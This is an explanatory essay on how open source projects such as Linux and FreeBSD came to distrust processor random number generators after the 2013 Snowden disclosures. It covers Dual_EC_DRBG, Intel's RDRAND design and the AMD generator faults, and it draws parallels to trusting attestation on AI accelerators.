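# Open source distrust of hardware cryptography after 2013, and what it suggests for trusting AI chips and their attestation

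## What was disclosed in 2013

Most modern processors contain a hardware random number generator, a circuit that turns physical noise into random bits, which operating systems can use when making secret keys for encrypted traffic. In September 2013, British and American newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had worked for years to weaken commercial encryption, including in chips. FreeBSD, Linux and other open source projects, whose code anyone may read and change, then limited how far they relied on the generators inside processors. Most of that trust later returned. The episode is relevant to the newer question of whether one party could check another's AI training by relying on what the other's chips report, because that party would also have to decide how far to trust a device it cannot look inside.

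### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone who holds a particular number, the key, can read it. The scrambling method is normally public, so secrecy depends on the key. If a computer generates a 128-bit key as randomly as 128 fair coin tosses, an attacker faces about 2^128 equally likely guesses, far more than all the computers in the world could try. Entropy measures how unpredictable data is to an attacker, and n bits of entropy mean about 2^n equally likely guesses.

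A long key can still have little entropy. If the machine that made a 128-bit key picked it from a list of 2^32 possibilities, the key would look like any other, but an attacker who knew about the list would have only about four billion candidates to try, which is easy for one ordinary computer. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, noted that cryptography also uses random numbers for other purposes, including authentication challenges and generating prime numbers, and warned that if you break the generator, "most of the time you break the entire security system".

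Random number generators and hash functions are both cryptographic primitives, the basic building blocks of encryption. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the input produces a very different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from its hash or to find two inputs with the same hash.

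A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Software typically hashes the document and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that a holder of the private key signed exactly that document. The check establishes only possession of the private key, so if a weak random number generator produced a key that somebody else can guess, that person can forge signatures that pass.

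A backdoor is a hidden, deliberate weakness that lets anyone who knows about it defeat a system's security. The random number generator is an attractive target because every key made from its output inherits the weakness. Users can check open source software for backdoors by reading the code, but a processor is a sealed chip with up to billions of transistors, and its detailed design is usually a trade secret. Users see only the instructions that go in and the results that come out.

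### Bullrun and the encryption chips

The Guardian, The New York Times and ProPublica worked on the documents together and published their reports on September 5, 2013. *Revealed* (Ball, Borger and Greenwald, 2013) and *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues) both described Bullrun, the NSA's code name for its effort to defeat encryption. The methods included custom-built supercomputers, court orders, stolen keys, influence over technical standards and secret collaboration with technology companies. The mathematics of encryption still seemed largely sound. Snowden had said in June that properly implemented strong cryptography was one of the few things people could rely on, but that the NSA often got around it through poorly secured computers at either end.

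The best primary evidence is NSA's *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), three pages from the intelligence budget request ("Sigint" is signals intelligence, or electronic eavesdropping). The project cost $298.6 million in 2011 and $275.4 million in 2012, and the agency asked for $254.9 million for 2013, including about $215 million for contract services. According to the request, the project engages American and foreign companies to influence their products' designs, covertly or openly. The resulting changes are close to the textbook definition of a backdoor, because the agency can exploit the products if it knows of the changes in advance, while to "the consumer and other adversaries" the systems' security "remains intact."

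The first listed use of the money is to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems, IT systems, networks, and endpoint communications devices" that targets use. The list includes eleven other uses, among them access deals with telephone carriers and buying products for evaluation. So the widely repeated figure of $250 million a year is the budget of the whole project, and the share spent on sabotage is unknown.

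The documents contain less about chips. The New York Times' *Secret Documents Reveal N.S.A. Campaign Against Encryption* reproduced excerpts with notes. One of the agency's goals for 2013 was to finish "enabling" (its word for making a product exploitable) certain encryption chips in devices that protect web traffic and virtual private networks, the encrypted links that companies run between their offices. The Times blacked out the words that described the chips. According to its note, the agency planned to decode traffic from one of two such chips, either by getting the manufacturers to insert backdoors or by exploiting a design flaw. Ball and colleagues made a stronger claim in ProPublica, that the project had already found ways into some encryption chips by one of the same two routes. The difference between the routes matters for judging suppliers, because a manufacturer has to cooperate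 in inserting a backdoor but may not know that the agency is exploiting a flaw.

More than two years later, The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) restored the blacked-out words: "the two leading encryption chips". The article offered this as a hint and said it did not prove which products the agency had reached. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, declined to guess which companies were involved and said he suspected "only a minority of products" had this problem.

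An unnamed person also told the Times that an American manufacturer had agreed to put a backdoor into new computer equipment before shipping it to a foreign intelligence target. This claim rests on a single source, and no published document supports it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence responded the next day that no one should be surprised that the agencies try to counter their adversaries' encryption. It complained that the stories revealed "specific and classified details" but did not dispute any of them.

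### Dual_EC_DRBG

The case with the fullest public record involves an algorithm rather than a chip. The algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, stretches a short secret number into a long sequence of random-looking bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2006 as one of four recommended random number generators.

The generator uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but undoing the multiplication is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. The standard supplies two fixed points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s as its state. In each round, it computes sQ and outputs most of the result, and it computes sP to get the next state.

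The generator's security therefore depends on how P and Q were chosen. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that some number e must exist for which P = eQ, and that the standard did not explain how Q was chosen. Finding e from the two points alone is infeasible, but whoever creates the points can pick e first and calculate one point from the other. That person can then use e to work out the generator's secret state from its output and predict all later output. Schneier, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, called such secret numbers a "skeleton key" and noted that 32 bytes of output would be enough, so an eavesdropper would need to monitor only one encrypted web connection.

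Neither Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, nor Schneier claimed to know that anyone held the key. NIST said in slides presented in December 2013 that the points came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA", and that someone had raised the problem before the 2007 talk, in a meeting of X9, an American standards committee for the financial industry. The standard let implementers generate their own points, but a product could get federal certification only with the supplied ones, which made that option much less useful.

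*Dual EC* (2015), a history of the affair, describes how most cryptographers considered the algorithm "dead and gone" by the end of 2007, after that year's warnings. But it was still running in products. RSA, one of the best-known security companies, had made it the default generator in its BSAFE toolkit in 2004, and other companies built BSAFE into their own software. In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that set this default, citing two people familiar with the contract. That was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company about the algorithm.

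RSA "categorically" denied having entered a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew was flawed. The denial was narrow, according to a commentary from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center. RSA probably did not know of the flaw in 2004. It said it had kept the generator "as an option" after 2007, but that does not explain why the generator remained the default.

The evidence that the NSA planted the weakness on purpose is strong but incomplete. Ball and colleagues reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" it, and quoted one in which the agency says it "became the sole editor" of the standard. The newspapers did not release those memos in full, and nobody has published the secret value e. In January 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called the failure to drop support for the algorithm "regrettable" and wrote only of "the potential for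 a trapdoor". Still, an innocent explanation would be fairly strained, because the agency supplied the constants, had a funded program to influence standards, and kept backing the algorithm after the flaw was public.

NIST advised against the algorithm in September 2013. On April 21, 2014, NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of the revised standard, citing both its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence", and told users to move to one of the other three generators. The final version followed in June 2015. The 2014 removal came almost seven years after the conference talk, even though the suspicious constants were in a public document. If the same property had been in a chip's circuits, Shumow and Ferguson would have had no such document to examine.

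### What came out later about suppliers

The best-established case of a compromised supplier is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The Washington Post reported its real ownership in 2020, drawing on the CIA's internal history of the operation. According to a passage quoted in Electrospaces' *Some new snippets from the Snowden documents* (2023), the CIA and the BND, the German foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it together until 1993, and the CIA then owned it alone until 2018. The machines were weak by design, and governments in more than 60 countries used them. Electrospaces disputes the passage's further claim that Soviet and East German intelligence also exploited the machines, because no document supports it.

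The evidence on Cavium, an American chip designer, is much weaker. It comes from a footnote in Jacob Appelbaum's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Communication in a world of pervasive surveillance*. Appelbaum, who had worked on the Snowden documents as a journalist, wrote that one of them lists Cavium as a successful "enabled" vendor of processors. Nobody has released the document, so the claim rests on Appelbaum's account alone. Computer Weekly's *New revelations from the Snowden archive surface* brought the footnote to wider notice in September 2023 and stressed that Appelbaum does not suggest that Cavium took part or knew. A company could be compromised without knowing, since Maass's *Core Secrets* had earlier reported from other Snowden documents that the agency used secret operatives to penetrate companies.

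Marvell, which bought Cavium in 2018 and now also designs custom chips for AI, denied the claim. Hussain, a Cavium co-founder who had become a president of Marvell, wrote to customers that neither company had "knowingly" built in or kept a backdoor. He said that some of Cavium's software libraries included Dual_EC_DRBG before 2014 but its chips did not, and that around 80 products with chips from various vendors implemented the same algorithm. This could be the whole explanation if "enabled" referred to those libraries, but the denial covers only what the company knew. Appelbaum told The Register that Marvell was "answering a question that no one asked" (interview excerpted in Tsai, 2023).

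No public document shows that anyone sabotaged the random number generators in processors made by Intel or by VIA, a smaller Taiwanese chipmaker. Neither the 2013 stories nor the words that The Intercept restored name a chipmaker. The budget line about web and private-network devices probably refers to dedicated networking hardware rather than RDRAND, the processor instruction that reads Intel's generator, but the wording is too vague to be sure. Eleven days after the first stories, Schneier (2013) wrote in *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* that he had "no idea" whether the NSA had persuaded Intel to weaken its generator, but he was sure that the agency could have.

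The lack of evidence against Intel and VIA is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if the whole archive were public. Ewen MacAskill, one of the reporters who met Snowden in Hong Kong, has estimated that about 1 percent of it was published, according to Computer Weekly. Appelbaum, who had seen more of it than the public has, writes that the processor makers with "enabled" products remain largely unknown. Developers choosing a design in late 2013 therefore knew that the agency had the intent and the budget to compromise chips, but not which chips it had compromised.

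Some proposals for verifying AI training would require a similar kind of trust. A company or state (the prover) would train its models on AI accelerators, which are chips built for that work. Another party (the verifier) would rely on attestation, in which the chips produce signed reports of their identity and the software they have loaded. These reports are trustworthy only if the signing key stays secret and the circuits around it work as claimed, and the verifier can check either condition no better than a Linux user in 2013 could check the inside of an Intel processor. In the 2013 budget request, the NSA listed the exploitation of "foreign trusted computing platforms and technologies" among the uses of money. Trusted computing is the older name for the family of techniques that includes attestation.

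## How a processor makes random numbers, and why tests cannot clear it

Intel's random number generator, which first shipped in 2012 in the Ivy Bridge family, is the best documented of those built into processors. Most of what outsiders know about its design comes from Intel and from a review that Intel paid for.

### From noise to a finished number

A processor's random numbers start in a latch, a tiny circuit that can settle into one of two states, 0 or 1. About three billion times a second, the latch returns to the point where it is balanced between them, and thermal noise, the random motion of electrons in the silicon, tips it into one state or the other. No latch is perfectly balanced, so after every bit a feedback circuit moves a little electric charge to make the opposite result slightly more likely next time. The raw bits are still imperfect. For example, a chip may produce more ones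 than zeros, or each bit may depend slightly on the bits before it.

The chip groups the raw bits into blocks of 256 and runs a health test on each, counting how often six short patterns appear. A healthy block has between 110 and 164 ones, for instance. About 1 percent of truly random blocks fail the test. The chip treats the noise circuit as working only while at least 128 of the last 256 blocks are healthy. *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (Hamburg, Kocher and Marson, 2012) says the tests are meant to catch a circuit that is stuck on a simple pattern, such as all zeros. They do not measure entropy, because nobody can measure it directly.

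The next step, conditioning, concentrates the entropy using AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), a widely used cipher that uses a key to turn one 128-bit block into another. The chip runs the raw bits through AES with a fixed, non-secret key that is the same in every chip, compressing every 256 raw bits into 128. If the 256 raw bits contain at least 128 bits of entropy, the result should be fully random. Two such results make a 256-bit seed.

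Half of the seed goes into the key of a second AES stage and half into the starting value of a counter. The chip encrypts successive counter values, and each encryption gives a 128-bit block of output. This stage adds no randomness, since the same seed always leads to the same output. It follows one of the three designs that stayed in the NIST standard after NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG. The chip may make up to 512 blocks from one seed, although Intel's simulations suggest it switches to a fresh seed within 22 blocks even under heavy load.

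A program gets up to 64 bits of this output at a time with the RDRAND instruction. Intel later added a second instruction, RDSEED, which skips the stretching stage and supplies conditioned bits for software that seeds its own generator. Intel (2018) explains in its programmers' guide that the conditioner alternates between supplying RDSEED and seeding RDRAND, so no program can obtain a value that also seeds RDRAND. Both instructions set a one-bit signal, the carry flag, to 1 if the number is valid and 0 if it is not. A failed RDRAND also returns zero. An Intel chip therefore never delivers 64 zero bits as a valid number, a bias that Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* describes as generally small enough to ignore. Intel tells programmers to rely on the flag alone.

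### The 2012 review

Intel commissioned the review from Cryptography Research, a San Francisco security company, and gave the reviewers detailed documentation and access to the main developers. The reviewers worked with data that Intel had collected from pre-production chips and had no Ivy Bridge chips themselves. The pre-production chips let testers read the raw bits, but Intel disables that access in the chips it sells.

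The raw bits from a typical chip favoured one value over the other by 12 percentage points, a split of roughly 56 to 44, and one outlier came close to 25 points. Correlations between neighbouring bits were at most a few percent. Hamburg and colleagues estimated the entropy of 45 chips in several ways. Even the most pessimistic estimates for the worst chips were above half a bit of entropy per raw bit, the level the conditioning step needs.

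The design has a large safety margin beyond that. At startup, the chip feeds at least 33,024 raw bits from healthy blocks into the first AES key. Even at 0.004 bits of entropy per raw bit, they would still supply about 132 bits of entropy, just enough for a 128-bit key.

The reviewers found a weakness in the health tests. The design included an optional filter between the noise circuit and the tests, and with it on, many blocks passed even when the circuit was stuck at 1 for 96 percent of the time. Software on a production chip could not have detected this either. Intel left the filter off in the first generation and planned to run the tests on all or most of the raw bits in later generations.

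They concluded that the output was good enough to use directly as cryptographic keys. Even so, they thought it "most prudent" to combine the generator with a computer's other sources of entropy, so that security would not depend on one component, and they recommended that operating systems do this with RDRAND. They gave this advice 18 months before the Snowden stories about encryption, so it did not start as a reaction to the NSA.

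The review is good evidence that Intel's engineers designed a competent generator, but weak evidence against sabotage. Intel supplied both the documents and the data, and neither could show that the chips on sale matched the design. The reviewers also set out to check whether anyone could feasibly tell the output from perfect randomness, and a generator with a well-made backdoor would pass that test.

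Outsiders could not easily repeat the work. In their May 2014 slides, *Randomness generation*, the cryptographers Bernstein and Lange asked, "Does RDRAND actually work properly?" Under the question they listed three Intel design documents from the review's references, all marked as unpublished.

Intel has a good reason to seal the generator in the chips it sells. According to Intel's guide, a processor's usual test connections could undermine the generator's security, presumably because an attacker could use them too. But closing them also deprives owners of their best way to check the noise circuit.

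### Why output tests cannot prove honesty

Hamburg and colleagues wrote that no practical test of a generator's output can confirm that it is random. This is because the generator's last stage uses AES, a cipher. The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone who lacks the key, and cryptographers would consider the cipher broken if it did not. If a chip ignored its noise circuit and started from a seed that the manufacturer knew, the manufacturer could calculate every number the chip would ever produce. To everyone else, the numbers would look exactly like those from a chip that used its noise circuit.

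Statistical tests check for things like too many ones or patterns that repeat too often, and AES removes all such traces. In the review, the raw bits had an obvious bias, yet the finished output "easily passed" a standard set of tests from NIST. The reviewers expected the output to go on looking random even if the noise circuit degraded severely, so a much worse circuit would have passed too. They acknowledged that this kind of processing makes faults in the noise circuit harder to see.

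A suspicious customer might instead try to guess the seed. If the chip chose among only 2^32 seeds, a computer testing a billion per second could try them all in about 4 seconds. With 2^128 possible seeds, the same computer would need about 10^22 years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

The second figure, the search time an attacker faces, is normally a reason to trust encryption, but it would protect a dishonest manufacturer just as well. If the chip's numbers depended on a 128-bit secret that only the manufacturer knew, a customer would need the same 10^22 years to find it, and collecting more output would not help. Tests can therefore expose a broken chip or a careless saboteur who left too few seeds, but a clean result is almost no evidence against a careful saboteur.

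### What users can check and what they must believe

Many processors also have instructions for AES encryption, and these are much easier to trust. AES is a public function with exactly one right answer for any key and block. A user can run the same encryption in ordinary software, or on a competitor's chip, and compare the results. Everyday use also reveals errors, because a message that one machine encrypts wrongly will not decrypt properly on another.

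A tester cannot check RDRAND's output against a correct answer, because any 64-bit number is about as plausible as any other and a second call gives a different one. The user needs a number that nobody else can predict. Whether anyone can predict it depends on what they know, and a tester cannot learn that by examining the number.

Even for AES, the comparison cannot cover every key and block, so a chip could in principle give wrong answers on a few rare inputs. A correct answer also does not show that the chip kept the key secret, so users have to trust that it did. Similarly, a valid digital signature does not rule out a second copy of the signing key.

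At startup, Intel's chip feeds known bits through the generator's health tests and AES stages and compares the result with a stored answer, which Intel calls a known-answer test. The noise circuit has no known answer, so the chip can only test it statistically. Production chips offer no way to put chosen bits into the generator, so their owners can't repeat the known-answer tests and have to trust even the parts that could in principle be checked.

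### AMD's faulty generators

Generators also fail by accident. AMD uses its own circuits for the same two instructions as Intel, and several of them have failed. Two separate faults got attention in 2019, and people confused them often enough that Kjellström (2020) pointed out the difference in *Some AMD cpus with RDRAND fail to produce random numbers after suspend/resume*.

The older fault affected some AMD chips from before 2017. RDRAND no longer worked properly after the computer woke from sleep. Users first reported the problem around 2014. In May 2019 a commenter on the Linux bug report, *rdrand instruction fails after resume on AMD family 22 CPU*, was still asking for someone to raise its priority.

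That August, in *x86/CPU/AMD*, the AMD engineer Lendacky (2019) traced the fault to the BIOS, the vendor's low-level software that starts a computer. The BIOS skipped necessary steps when the computer woke from sleep. Lendacky proposed that Linux remove RDRAND from the list of features that these chips advertise to programs. The instruction would still run, so a program that did not check the list could keep using it.

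In the discussion that followed, the kernel developer Pavel Machek asked whether this was the backdoor people had feared, and whether the chips gave zeros or "random-looking but predictable numbers". Theodore Ts'o, who then maintained Linux's random number generator, replied that neglect was enough to explain the failure. He was very probably right, since a saboteur would be unlikely to choose a failure that ordinary users could notice.

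The second fault was cruder. On AMD's Ryzen 3000 processors, released in July 2019, RDRAND always returned the same value, with every bit set to 1. Buyers noticed because their computers would not start. Newer versions of systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, relied on RDRAND and failed when it kept returning the same value. Soller (2019) warned on July 8, in *AMD Ryzen 3000 series fails to boot*, that version 19.04 of Ubuntu, a popular Linux system, would not start on these machines without new firmware or a corrected systemd.

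Ubuntu's fix, described on Launchpad's page for the bug, discards two values known to be faulty and uses another random source when they appear. AMD's own fix took about a month to reach users through motherboard makers, according to Phoronix's *AMD Ryzen 3000 Series Playing Nicely With Latest Linux Distros*. Ubuntu 18.04 had an older systemd and started normally on the same processors, so its users would have had no such warning that RDRAND was broken.

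Petkov (2019), in *x86/rdrand*, then added a check to Linux that made the kernel (the core of the operating system) read RDRAND several times at startup and print a warning if the value never changed. The check, described in a code comment as a "stupid sanity-check", would pass a generator that merely counted upward. It also covered only RDRAND. Paulyshka (March 2025), in *x86/rdrand*, proposed a similar check for RDSEED, because on one AMD chip RDRAND worked but RDSEED returned a constant. A fault that the kernel catches can still affect other programs. *x86/CPU/AMD*, a change proposed in April 2026, dealt with an older chip that failed the kernel's startup test but still advertised RDRAND to programs, some of which then crashed.

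The Zen 5 fault of October 2025 was harder to spot because most of the numbers were fine. Price (2025), in *x86/amd*, reported that on AMD's Zen 5 processors more than 10 percent of the RDSEED results marked as successful could be zero. A working generator should give a 32-bit zero about once in four billion tries. The carry flag, which marks success, was 1 each time, so a program that followed the instructions would have accepted the zeros. Price, an engineer at Meta according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD confirms security vulnerability on Zen 5 based CPUs*, reliably reproduced the fault with a stress test that called RDSEED constantly while filling about 90 percent of the memory. A short test on an idle machine might well have missed it.

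A week later, AMD published a security bulletin confirming that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED were faulty and the 64-bit form was not. It rated the severity as high. On October 28, Linux developers merged a fix (Price, 2025, *x86/CPU/AMD*) that hid RDSEED on Zen 5 unless the chip had new enough microcode, the internal code that a vendor can update after sale. AMD had new microcode ready for servers but not yet for desktops, so some users of CachyOS, a Linux system built for recent processors, found that their desktops would no longer start because the software required RDSEED. Most of the remaining fixes came out in November and December.

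Linux's own generator probably suffered no damage. Jason Donenfeld, who now maintains it, calculated that it would take in 768 bits from RDSEED before first use, even with no other source. Losing a tenth of them would leave about 688, well above the 256 it needs.

Donenfeld (2025), in *x86/amd*, was more concerned about RDRAND, which gets its seeds from the same source. If some of the zeros had ended up in a seed, RDRAND would have stretched it into output that still looked random, and Linux developers would have had trouble detecting the problem from that output. So Donenfeld asked AMD's engineers, who could look inside the processor. Snowhill (2025), in *x86/amd*, quotes the answer from Borislav Petkov, by then at AMD, that as far as he knew RDRAND was not affected.

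## What open source projects changed in 2013 and 2014

No test can show whether RDRAND is trustworthy, so operating system developers had to decide how much to rely on it. On Linux, FreeBSD and similar systems, programs can get random numbers by reading a file called /dev/random. The kernel can supply the processor's numbers directly or combine them with other unpredictable data first. In most of the changes in this period, projects stopped using the processor's numbers directly and began combining them with other data. Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, all kept using the hardware.

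### How mixing works

A computer has other sources of randomness, most of them weak. An outsider cannot easily predict, to a tiny fraction of a second, when a user will press a key, a disk will finish reading or a network packet will arrive. The kernel collects these timings in a block of memory called the entropy pool. When a program requests random bytes, the kernel runs the pool's contents through a hash function. Many systems then seed a cipher with the hash, and the cipher generates as many random bytes as programs need.

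Mixing hashes the inputs together, so an attacker has to get every input right to calculate the hash. Suppose the pool has three independent inputs: RDRAND numbers that the attacker knows completely (0 bits of entropy), keyboard timings with 40 bits, and disk timings with 90 bits. The attacker faces 2^0 × 2^40 × 2^90 = 2^130 combinations, so the seed has about 130 bits of entropy. If the kernel had used RDRAND alone, the attacker would have needed one guess, but when it is mixed with the other inputs, the backdoored source adds no entropy and doesn't reduce the total.

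The bits add up like this only under three conditions. The hash must be large enough to hold the total. A 256-bit hash can hold at most 256 bits of entropy, so 130 bits fit easily. The sources must also be independent, because disk timings add nothing if an attacker can work them out from the keyboard timings. Finally, each source must deliver its number without access to the others' numbers, because a source with access could be built to produce a number that influences the result.

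Mixing also cannot make up for missing entropy. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, may have little entropy because it often has no keyboard and may start as an exact copy of another machine. Suppose a new one has only 20 bits of entropy apart from RDRAND. If RDRAND's output is unpredictable, the seed is strong. If an attacker knows that output, only 2^20 (about a million) possible seeds remain, and an ordinary computer can try them all in seconds. Mixing therefore protects well against a compromised RDRAND on a laptop that has been running all day, but poorly on a new server that makes its keys in the first minute.

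### The argument in Linux before the leaks

Linux developers were arguing about the processor's random number generator at least two years before the Snowden stories. In July 2011, during a discussion of how the kernel should support it, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has final authority over its code, told doubters not to "bother with stupid arguments about electron microscopes". Van de Ven (2011), in *random*, quoted the remark in a reply.

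Ts'o (2012) made a fuller argument in *random* on July 5, 2012. At the time, get_random_bytes(), a function that other parts of the kernel call for random numbers, returned RDRAND's output directly on processors that had the instruction. Ts'o proposed that it always draw on the entropy pool, with RDRAND as one of the pool's inputs. Ts'o thought it unlikely that the US government had paid Intel to plant a backdoor, but wrote that it was "impossible for them to prove otherwise". As an example of a backdoor, Ts'o described a chip that counts upward and encrypts each count with a key known to the NSA. Under the proposal, code that needed the hardware's speed could still call a separate function if its developers were willing to trust the manufacturer.

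Torvalds (2012), in *random*, rejected the patch 23 minutes later with "NAK NAK NAK", the kernel developers' word for a rejection. He argued that a backdoor would be a public relations disaster for Intel, which gave the company "huge incentives to be trustworthy". Linux's own pool had known weaknesses, which the rest of Ts'o's patches were meant to fix. Torvalds thought someone was more likely to crack the pool on a small embedded device, where few unpredictable events happen, than to find Intel's generator both untrustworthy and crackable. He suggested an "extra scary mode", off by default, for people with a real reason for distrust. In this mode, the kernel would mix RDRAND into the pool before producing any output.

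Matt Mackall, who had maintained the generator before Ts'o, replied the same afternoon. Mackall (2012), in *random*, agreed that Intel's hardware was "very probably not backdoored" but did not accept reputation as a safeguard. He wrote that the big American telephone companies had been caught helping the NSA spy on Americans and were still doing it after Congress changed the law retroactively. A backdoor would not need a corporate decision, since one well-placed engineer could weaken the AES stage. He advised using the hardware's numbers, "but not raw".

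Mackall was more convincing about incentives. A company's reputation suffers only if somebody finds the backdoor, and Ts'o had just explained why nobody could find a good one by looking at the output. Torvalds was right that a kernel without RDRAND would be less safe in practice, but Ts'o had not quite proposed removing it, because its output would still have gone into the entropy pool. All three accepted mixing RDRAND with other sources, but they disagreed about whether to do this for everyone or only for users who were worried.

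By the end of July, Ts'o had accepted a patch from H. Peter Anvin, an Intel engineer, that combined RDRAND's numbers with the pool's output on every processor that had the instruction. Ts'o cut what he called an "extended advertisement for RDRAND" from the patch's description. He objected that programs written to depend on a very fast /dev/random would work properly only on Intel's newest processors. That might suit Intel, he argued, but it was bad programming.

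### FreeBSD's reversal

FreeBSD had used a software generator called Yarrow since 2000. Schneier, Kelsey and Ferguson designed it, and Ferguson later helped to expose the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. *A Deep Dive into FreeBSD's Kernel RNG* (Freeman and Gurney, 2017) describes how Yarrow works. It hashes incoming data with SHA-256, a standard 256-bit hash function, into a fast pool and a slow pool. When a program requests random bytes, Yarrow produces them by encrypting successive counter values with AES, much as Intel's chip does.

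On a computer with a hardware generator, however, FreeBSD bypassed Yarrow and supplied the hardware's numbers instead. Belousov (2012), in *svn commit*, made RDRAND one of these generators on September 5, 2012, exactly a year before the newspapers published their stories about encryption. The kernel encrypted numbers from Padlock, VIA's equivalent, with AES before passing them on. After reading Intel's papers, Belousov left that step out for RDRAND because "Intel claims that sanitization is performed in hardware". A fellow developer and a member of the security team reviewed the change. FreeBSD thus began to rely on RDRAND alone two months after Linux developers, after a debate, had decided against doing so.

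FreeBSD developers were already reconsidering how to use hardware random number generators before the September 2013 stories. FreeBSD's *2013-08 DevSummit Security session* (2013) lists two options on the agenda for an August 26 meeting in Cambridge, which were to feed the generators' output into Yarrow or its successor, or to supply /dev/random with it directly. The first Snowden leaks had appeared in June, so the timing does not show that the developers would have changed course without them.

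At their September 2013 meeting in Malta, FreeBSD's developers decided to stop sending the output of the hardware random number generators RDRAND and Padlock straight to /dev/random. According to the project's *EuroBSDcon 2013 Developer Summit Special Status Report* (2013), version 10 would "backtrack" and feed that output into Yarrow, a software generator, instead. Programs could still read the hardware generators directly, "but we cannot trust them any more".

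The press exaggerated this change. The Register's *FreeBSD abandoning hardware randomness* reported that the developers had decided to stop using hardware generators, but then quoted the passage about feeding their output into Yarrow, which contradicts that. Help Net Security's *FreeBSD ditches suspect hardware-based crypto* had a similar headline, but its text correctly explained that the project would stop relying "solely" on the hardware. In version 10, the numbers from RDRAND and Padlock still went into the seed, but they could no longer determine the output by themselves.

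FreeBSD's */dev/random should not make direct usage of hardware RNG*, published on January 14, 2014, warned that someone who controlled a hardware generator could predict the output of /dev/random and perhaps recover encryption keys. The correction for the older versions 8 and 9 disabled Intel's and VIA's generators by default, though owners could turn them back on with a setting. Chamberlain's *possible /dev/random compromise (misplaced trust in RDRAND / Padlock entropy sources)* identified the affected versions for Debian, a Linux project that also published an edition built on FreeBSD's kernel. FreeBSD had turned on VIA's generator in version 9.1, Intel's in 9.2 and both in 8.4. Chamberlain pointed out that only the new code in version 10 could use the hardware safely, so the older versions gave up a source of entropy to avoid depending on it.

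Developers in Malta spent as much effort on the other inputs, which a mixing design needs. They had already fixed bugs that fed the pool long runs of zeros from the network code. They also wanted to drop a startup script that supplied mostly fixed data and, in the words of the summit report, "pretends that is actually entropy". Paweł Dawidek had a patch that timed how long the kernel took to attach each device at startup, which gave about 4 good bits per device. If the timings were independent, five devices would give the 20 bits of the virtual machine above, and a 128-bit key would need 32 devices. The developers also worried about cloned virtual machines, because if an installer makes the keys for remote login and someone then copies the machine, every copy has the same keys.

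Since version 11, FreeBSD has used Fortuna by default. Ferguson, Schneier and Tadayoshi Kohno designed it as the successor to Yarrow. Fortuna spreads incoming data over 32 pools and draws on each successive pool less often, so the later pools can collect a lot of entropy between uses. This helps the generator recover even if an attacker has learned its state and can predict some of its inputs.

Freeman and Gurney measured how much entropy FreeBSD's ordinary sources supplied on real and virtual machines that they kept as busy as they could. Without RDRAND, no sample reached 1 bit of entropy per 8-bit byte of raw data, and they thought Linux was not really any better. They concluded that the volume of data made up for this. At half a bit per byte, for example, 512 bytes would be enough for a 256-bit seed. That is less reassuring for a machine that has just started and has had little time to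 collect data. They also called RDRAND the best available source of high-value entropy, so if it worked as claimed, it contributed more than any other input, even though the developers trusted it least.

Mixing entropy sources makes it easy to drop one later. In October 2025, after the RDSEED fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, obrien (2025), a FreeBSD developer, listed RDSEED as a separate source so that owners could disable it and keep the rest.

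### Linux after the leaks

After the September 2013 stories, Ts'o wrote on Google Plus that he was relieved to have "resisted pressure from Intel engineers", who wanted RDRAND to be the only source for /dev/random. Schneier quoted the remark on September 16 and added that he had always been wary of Intel's push for programs to use the generator directly, without a software generator such as Fortuna in between. The pressure is not evidence of a backdoor. Engineers proud of a fast, well-designed generator would want people to use it, and the review Intel had paid for recommended mixing.

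Kyle Condon started a petition under the heading "Linux: A NSA Approved Partner" that asked the Linux developers to remove RDRAND from /dev/random. It closed with five signatures, according to Linux Magazine's *Linus Says No Backdoor in Linux*. Torvalds told the petitioners to read the code and learn about cryptography. He wrote that Linux used RDRAND as "_one_ of many inputs into the random pool", so it improved the random numbers even if the NSA had put a backdoor in it.

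The calculations above mostly support Torvalds. RDRAND adds entropy against an attacker who doesn't know the backdoor, and against the NSA it would leave the entropy unchanged. Without it, a fresh virtual machine would have had only its 20 bits against any attacker. But Torvalds didn't mention that even with RDRAND, the NSA would need only a million guesses on that machine, and he said little about how Linux combined the numbers. The kernel hashed the pool first and then combined the result with RDRAND's number using XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If the two numbers are unrelated, XOR can't make the hash easier to guess. The worry was that a thoroughly compromised processor could see the finished hash and supply a number to cancel it.

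Ts'o twice changed when the kernel mixes in RDRAND's output. On September 22, he proposed mixing it in earlier, so that it would return to the pool and be hashed again before any output left the kernel (Ts'o, 2013, *random*). This would reduce the effect of hardware defects, "either accidentally or maliciously introduced". On December 18, he made RDRAND's number the starting value of the hash, so the kernel has to get it from the processor before hashing the pool (Ts'o, 2013, *random*).

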